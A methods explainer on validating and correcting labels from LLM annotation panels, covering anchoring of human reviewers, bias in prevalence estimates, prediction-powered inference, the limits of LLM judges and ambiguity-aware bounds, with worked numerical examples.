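*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how much a human reference changes when people review a model's labels, which seems cheaper than having them label unaided. Crowd workers read 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines, and chose which of 20 themes applied to each. Five workers read each excerpt, and a theme counted as present if at least three of them chose it. Some groups of workers saw themes suggested by GPT-4, while others worked without help.

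GPT-4 had an average F1 of 0.47 against the labels of the unaided group and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions as a line of text. GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons, so the whole gain came from the difference in the human labels. Llama 3.1 70B's F1 rose similarly, from 0.44 to 0.79, when people saw its suggestions.

The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude about the conversations. In 4 excerpts, the unaided group found that people based their vaccine decisions on data, which made this the rarest of the three personal motivations on the list. The group that saw GPT-4's suggestions found it in 19, tied for second. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from an AI did not remove the effect. The majority in the unaided group chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 suggested. In the three groups that saw the suggestions, the majority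 chose 81% to 87% of them, whether or not the screen mentioned AI.

The unaided labels were not necessarily better. The task was subjective, agreement among the crowd workers was low to moderate, and with 20 themes to consider, a suggestion may have reminded a worker of a theme that was present. Experts who hadn't seen either set of labels could have judged how often this happened. Without them, it is unclear how much of the rise from 0.47 to 0.79 came from better labels and how much from workers going along with the model. Schroeder and colleagues studied only crowd workers, and experts may be harder to sway.

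Annotators who see the same suggestions will also agree with each other more, so a high alpha among them is no longer evidence that the codebook is clear. The suggestions didn't save time either, as people averaged 78 seconds per excerpt with GPT-4's text suggestions and 54 seconds without them, although part of the difference may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

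### A validation protocol

1. Write down what the labels are for, whose judgement they should reflect, the margin, and the lowest acceptable recall for each label that matters.

2. Draw a random sample from the data that the panel will label. Use part of it to develop the codebook and prompts, and set the rest aside for the test. Plan for at least 100 test items, 200 or more for yes-or-no questions, and more still if a rare label matters.

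3. Have at least three people label every test item on their own, without seeing the models' labels or each other's. Calculate their agreement before they discuss anything. If alpha is below 0.2, work out why before going further, and use new test items if the codebook changes.

4. Fix the model versions, settings, prompts and voting rule, and run the panel on the test items once.

5. Run the alt-test on the panel's vote if the same people labelled all the items, and the AltRA-Test if they did not. Do the same for the single model that did best on the development items. If the panel is to replace a human majority vote, compare it with one.

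6. Report precision and recall for each label, and give separate results for items on which the annotators disagreed. Add a 95% interval to every figure. If the panel finds 90 of 100 hateful posts, for example, the interval for its recall runs from about 83% to 94%. When several items come from the same document or author, calculate the intervals by resampling whole documents or authors, as Narayanan did with the articles in SummEval, because related items carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones.

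7. Test again when the data, the codebook or any of the models changes. Keep the human labels, since they can also help to correct estimates that use the panel's labels.

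## Correcting estimates with a small human sample

Researchers often need labels only to estimate a quantity, such as the share of posts that are hateful, the accuracy of a classifier, or the difference between two parties' manifestos. Even if a panel has passed a test against human annotators, an estimate based on its labels can still be badly wrong. If the panel's errors mostly go in the same direction, labeling more items won't cancel them out. The human labels from the test can correct much of this bias if they come from a random sample.

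### When the label is rare

Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts are hateful, and a panel correctly labels 98% of the hateful posts (its sensitivity, or recall) and 98% of the acceptable ones (its specificity).

| | Hateful | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel says hateful | 98 | 198 | 296 |
| Panel says acceptable | 2 | 9,702 | 9,704 |

The panel is 98% accurate, but two thirds of the posts it marks as hateful are acceptable, and it estimates the share of hateful posts at 3% when the truth is 1%. A classifier that makes no mistakes will flag only 98 of the 296 posts the panel marks as hateful, so a team that evaluates it against the panel's labels will measure its sensitivity as 33%. A classifier that repeats the panel's false alarms will score higher.

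*Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated this problem in radiology. Hospitals can test image-reading software on a large scale by having a language model extract the diagnosis from each radiologist's written report. In the simulation, 10% of 10,000 patients had a disease and the software was always right. When the extracted labels had perfect sensitivity but 90% specificity, the software's sensitivity appeared to be about 53%. (The abstract gives 95% specificity for this result, but that would produce 69%.) When 90% of patients had the disease, labels with 90% sensitivity made the software's specificity appear to be about 53%.

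These figures follow from the assumed error rates, so they don't show how often real labels are this bad, but errors of this size do occur in hospital records. *Label Accuracy in Electronic Health Records* compares recorded diagnoses of diabetes in pregnancy with a second source. Only 2% of records were false positives, but these made up 18.5% of the recorded diagnoses. The records also missed 564 cases, so the total was still nearly right, with 4,159 cases recorded and 3,952 confirmed. An accurate total is therefore weak evidence that the individual labels are accurate.

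If a team knows the panel's error rates, it can work backwards from the measured share. With sensitivity r and false positive rate f (one minus the specificity),

measured share = r × true share + f × (1 − true share)

true share = (measured share − f) / (r − f)

In the example, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives (0.0296 − 0.02) / (0.98 − 0.02) = 0.01, which is the true share. But when the label is rare, small errors in f change the result a lot. If the team estimates f at 2.5% when it is 2%, the corrected share falls to 0.5%, half the true value. At an estimate of 3%, it is negative. Errors of this size are likely, because even an estimate of f from 500 acceptable posts with human labels would have a standard error of 0.6 percentage points.

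At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues normally report the uncorrected share. They apply the correction when f exceeds about a tenth of the measured share, or when the gap between model and human labels approaches the smallest change they want to detect. They estimate both error rates on a random subsample of the same data, because the rates may differ between widely seen posts and other posts. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes both error rates in the estimation and lets them vary between groups of outputs.

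### How the choice of model and prompt changes a study's conclusion

Label errors can also create or hide differences between groups. Suppose that 10% of posts are hateful in each of two communities, and that a panel finds 90% of them in both. If it wrongly flags 2% of acceptable posts in the first community and 5% in the second, it will report that 10.8% and 13.5% of posts are hateful. With 5,000 posts from each community, this difference is highly statistically significant, even though the true rates are equal. Errors that are equally common in both groups make a real difference look smaller.

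In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often such errors change a study's conclusion. They collected 37 labelling tasks from published social science research and 2,361 hypotheses that researchers might test, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran one regression on the human labels and another on the labels from each combination of model and prompt. They used 18 models and five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels, and counted a model-based conclusion as wrong if it didn't match the one from the human labels.

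| | Finds a difference that people's labels don't show | Misses a difference | Reverses a difference | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 26.3% | 32.4% | 4.3% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.8% | 34.5% | 5.0% | 33.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

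The overall risk is half the sum of the first three columns, which gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the human labels. In real research, the share of wrong conclusions would depend on how many of the tested differences exist.

Baumann and colleagues call these wrong conclusions "LLM hacking", even when the researcher is honest. Deliberate hacking was very easy. In 94.4% of cases where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. When the human labels did show a difference, some combination hid it in 98.1% of cases and reversed it in 68.3%. Limiting the search to the seven best models lowered the first two figures only to about 70%.

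Accurate labels made wrong conclusions less likely but did not reliably prevent them. On one task, labels with an F1 of 0.93 still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Wrong conclusions were no less common on tasks where people agreed closely, and a model that passed the alt-test could still distort the conclusion. The error rate was highest, approaching 70%, when the result was close to the threshold for significance.

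Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the model's labels give 0.06, the study counts a missed difference, even though the results are nearly the same. The human result is also only an estimate. Baumann and colleagues report that their risk figures stayed largely stable when they allowed for this uncertainty, so borderline cases probably don't explain most of the problem. The models are now old, and each analysis used a single model with a single prompt. A panel's vote should vary less from one prompt to the next, but it would keep any bias the models share. A researcher who can choose the panel's members, prompts and voting rule after seeing the results also has many ways to get the answer they want.

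Baumann and colleagues recommend fixing these choices in advance and reporting the results for every combination tried. This makes hacking harder but doesn't remove the bias.

### Prediction-powered inference

A random sample with human labels can remove the bias without anyone knowing what causes it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a general method for this. For an average or a share, it comes down to one line:

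corrected estimate = panel's average over all items + average of (human label − panel label) over the sample

Suppose a panel labels 10,000 posts and marks 30% as hateful. People label a random 500 of them without seeing the panel's answers.

| 500 sampled posts | People say hateful | People say acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Panel says hateful | 120 | 35 |
| Panel says acceptable | 10 | 335 |

In the sample, the panel marks 155 posts (31%) as hateful and people mark 130 (26%), so the panel's share is 5 points too high. The corrected estimate is 30% − 5% = 25%.

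The standard error comes from the variance of the differences in the sample and the variance of the panel's labels. Each difference is 1, 0 or −1. The panel and the people disagree on 45 posts, or 9%, so the variance of the differences is 0.09 − 0.05² = 0.0875. The panel's labels have a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The standard error is then

√(0.0875 / 500 + 0.21 / 10,000) = 0.014

or 1.4 percentage points. (Strictly, the formula assumes that the 500 posts are not among the 10,000, but such a small overlap hardly matters.) The human labels alone would give √(0.26 × 0.74 / 500), or 2.0 points. Getting from 2.0 to 1.4 with human labels alone would take about 980 of them, so the panel is worth nearly as much as a second sample of the same size.

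| | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel alone | 30.0% | 0.5 | 29.1% to 30.9% |
| 500 human labels alone | 26.0% | 2.0 | 22.2% to 29.8% |
| Corrected | 25.0% | 1.4 | 22.3% to 27.7% |
| Corrected, panel weighted by 0.71 | 25.3% | 1.3 | 22.8% to 27.8% |

The panel's own interval is the narrowest but also the most misleading, because it accounts for chance and ignores bias.

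The correction works even if all the models make the same mistakes. Shared errors increase the disagreement with people, which widens the interval but doesn't make it invalid. The same approach works for medians and regression coefficients, and Angelopoulos and colleagues note that the version for averages is an old tool from survey sampling. The 500 posts must be a random sample from the same data as the rest, and the team must not have used them to choose the panel's prompt. To compare two communities, the team needs human labels from both. The correction doesn't change the labels on individual posts. The result estimates what these annotators would have said about all 10,000 posts, so it still includes any mistakes they make consistently.

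If the panel is poor, the basic correction can give a less precise estimate than the human labels alone. In this example, the correction would lose its advantage once the panel disagreed with people on about 18% of posts. The threshold is much lower for a rare label. There, if the panel had 98% sensitivity and specificity, 500 human labels would give a standard error of 0.65 points with the correction and 0.45 points without the panel.

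The solution is to multiply the panel's labels by a weight λ wherever they appear in the formula. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, and that a suitable choice guarantees a variance no higher than with human labels alone. Setting λ = 0 removes the panel's labels from the estimate, and λ = 1 gives the basic version. In the first example, the best weight is 0.71, which makes the panel and the 500 labels together equivalent to about 1,200 human labels. In the rare-label case, the best weight is about 0.3, which lowers the standard error to 0.37 points. In practice, a team has to estimate λ from its data, which adds a small error.

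Baumann and colleagues tested two related correction methods and found less benefit than this arithmetic suggests. Mixing human labels with uncorrected model labels showed a difference for 30% to 38% of the hypotheses where none existed. One of the methods reduced this to the intended 5% with only 100 human labels. But correction also increased the share of real differences missed, by up to 60 percentage points. Part of this loss is unavoidable, since analyses with uncorrected labels detect some real differences only by reporting too many differences overall.

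A more serious problem for the corrections is that 1,000 human labels alone, with an overall risk of about 20%, did better than any method that used models. In theory, well-weighted model labels shouldn't make an estimate less precise, but they can add very little when they correlate weakly with human labels or when people have already labelled much of the data. In some of these tasks, the human sample covered up to 70% of the dataset. A team should therefore calculate the interval both with and without the model labels before deciding that the panel has been useful.

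### How many human labels a judge can save

With an unlimited supply of unlabelled items and the best λ, each human label is worth

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the panel's labels and the human ones. A correlation of 0.71 doubles the value of the human labels, but it takes 0.95 to multiply it by ten.

In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) study how to estimate a model's accuracy when another model judges its answers. They prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's verdicts can reduce the number of human labels required by more than half.

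An example shows where the half comes from. Suppose a judge and a model each answer 950 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly and never get the same question wrong. The judge marks the model's answer as wrong whenever the two differ, which happens on 100 questions. The model is wrong on 50 of these and the judge on the other 50, so half of the marked answers are correct, and people have to find out which. By the formula above, with the judge's help each human label is worth about 1.9 labels used alone. If the judge and model share half of their errors, the judge misses 25 of the model's 50 mistakes, and the figure falls to about 1.3.

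The theorem matters most for evaluations of the newest models, where no stronger judge may exist. In experiments, Dorner and colleagues found even smaller savings than the theoretical limit.

The theorem doesn't cover judges that are more accurate than the model they evaluate. If a judge is right on 99% of yes-or-no questions, a model is right on 80%, and their errors are independent, each human label used with the judge is as informative as more than 16 human labels used alone. A strong panel can therefore save a lot of human labeling when it evaluates a small, cheap model. The theorem also doesn't limit estimates of how common something is in a set of texts, because it only concerns a model's accuracy. This is why the panel in the hate speech example could save slightly more than half of the human labels.

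### More items or more labels per item

A team that can afford 1,500 human labels could label 1,500 items once or 500 items three times. In *Don’t Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove that, with a large enough budget, labelling each item once is the more reliable way to tell which of two classifiers is better on a yes-or-no task. They also checked billions of combinations of accuracy, label quality and budget numerically and found no exception at smaller budgets.

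Suppose each annotator is right 80% of the time, so the majority of three is right 89.6% of the time. With labels of accuracy q, the expected gap between the two classifiers' scores is 2q − 1 times the real gap. That is 0.6 times the real gap with single labels and 0.79 times with majorities, so voting makes the expected gap 1.32 times as large. Labelling three times as many items instead helps more, because it reduces the random noise by a factor of √3, or 1.73. If single labels have accuracy q, voting with three labels multiplies the expected gap by 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is at most 1.5.

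The result can fail if the annotators' errors favour the worse classifier, for example because it was trained on some of the test items and learned their wrong labels. It can also fail if majority voting improves the labels mainly where that helps the better classifier, or if the items themselves are expensive to collect.

It also applies only to comparisons. Single labels may be enough to rank two classifiers correctly, but they give the wrong accuracy for both, since even a perfect classifier scores 80% against labels that are 80% correct. They also distort estimates of how common a label is. Suppose that most people would call 10% of posts hateful, and that each annotator disagrees with the majority on 10% of those posts and 10% of the rest. Single labels would give an estimate of 18%, and majority votes among three annotators would give 12%. Prediction-powered inference would not correct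 this error, because it treats the human labels as the truth. Collecting more labels per item makes sense here, as it does for the alt-test. If the team instead wants the average share of readers who find a post hateful, it is measuring individual opinions, and one label each on more posts is again the better choice.

For rare labels, it also matters which items people read. In the first example, 500 random posts would contain about five hateful ones, and finding five would give a 95% interval of roughly 0.3% to 2.3%. The team could instead spend the 500 labels on all 296 posts the panel flagged and 204 random ones from the rest. This would confirm 98 hateful posts, raising the lower limit to 0.98%. The upper limit wouldn't improve, because finding no hateful posts among the 204 would still allow about 140 among the 9,704 the panel didn't flag.

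More elaborate sampling plans send people the items on which the models seem least certain. The corrections remain valid if every item has a known, nonzero chance of selection and the calculation accounts for differences in those chances. In Baumann and colleagues' tests, the sampling plan mattered much less than whether the analysis corrected for the models' errors.

### When an item has no single right label

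All these corrections assume that each item has one correct label, which people can supply. For texts that allow more than one reading under the codebook, Nakamura and colleagues propose *ambiguity-aware bounds*, which leave the label undecided. For a yes-or-no label,

lower bound = share of texts that are clearly yes

upper bound = lower bound + share of texts that are ambiguous

If 22% of posts are clearly hateful and 12% are ambiguous, the share of hateful posts lies between 22% and 34%. The prediction-powered interval in the earlier example was less than half as wide as this range. A larger human sample would narrow that interval but not the 12-point range, because the range comes from the codebook's definitions rather than from chance.

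People can't usually check every text for ambiguity, so Nakamura and colleagues use disagreement among models as a first estimate, then correct it the same way they correct the panel's labels. Suppose the models disagree on 15% of all texts. In a random sample, they disagree on 16%, and careful readers judge 12% to be ambiguous. The corrected share of ambiguous texts is 15% + (12% − 16%) = 11%.

The researchers applied the bounds to a study of which countries present climate change as a security issue at the United Nations. Seven open-weight models labelled 4,525 passages from speeches, and the three researchers reviewed a random sample of 200. They judged 24 of these (12%) to be ambiguous. One borderline passage calls climate change "a grave threat to humankind's survival", which sounds like security language, but the definition also requires a passage to suggest a role for the Security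 Council, and this one doesn't.

The study's main results are regression coefficients, which compare the Security Council's permanent members and small island states with other countries. To get the lower bound for a coefficient, the method gives each ambiguous passage the label that would reduce the coefficient most, and for the upper bound, the label that would increase it most. These intervals were much wider than those from the models' uncorrected labels or from a correction that treated the human majority as the truth. They were wide enough that the choice of how to read the ambiguous passages could reverse the sign of a coefficient.

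The bounds are probably too wide for regressions. They allow one reading for an ambiguous speech by a permanent member and the opposite reading for a similar speech by an island state, although any consistent rule would treat the two alike. They also depend on a subjective decision about which texts are ambiguous, which one researcher finalized in this application. Nakamura and colleagues advise counting doubtful cases as ambiguous, because missing an ambiguous text makes the bounds too narrow, while adding a clear one only makes them wider.

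A team that gets a very wide range can write a more precise codebook and label the data again. If it only wants to know how readers divide over a text, it doesn't need the bounds and can base a corrected estimate on individual readers' labels.
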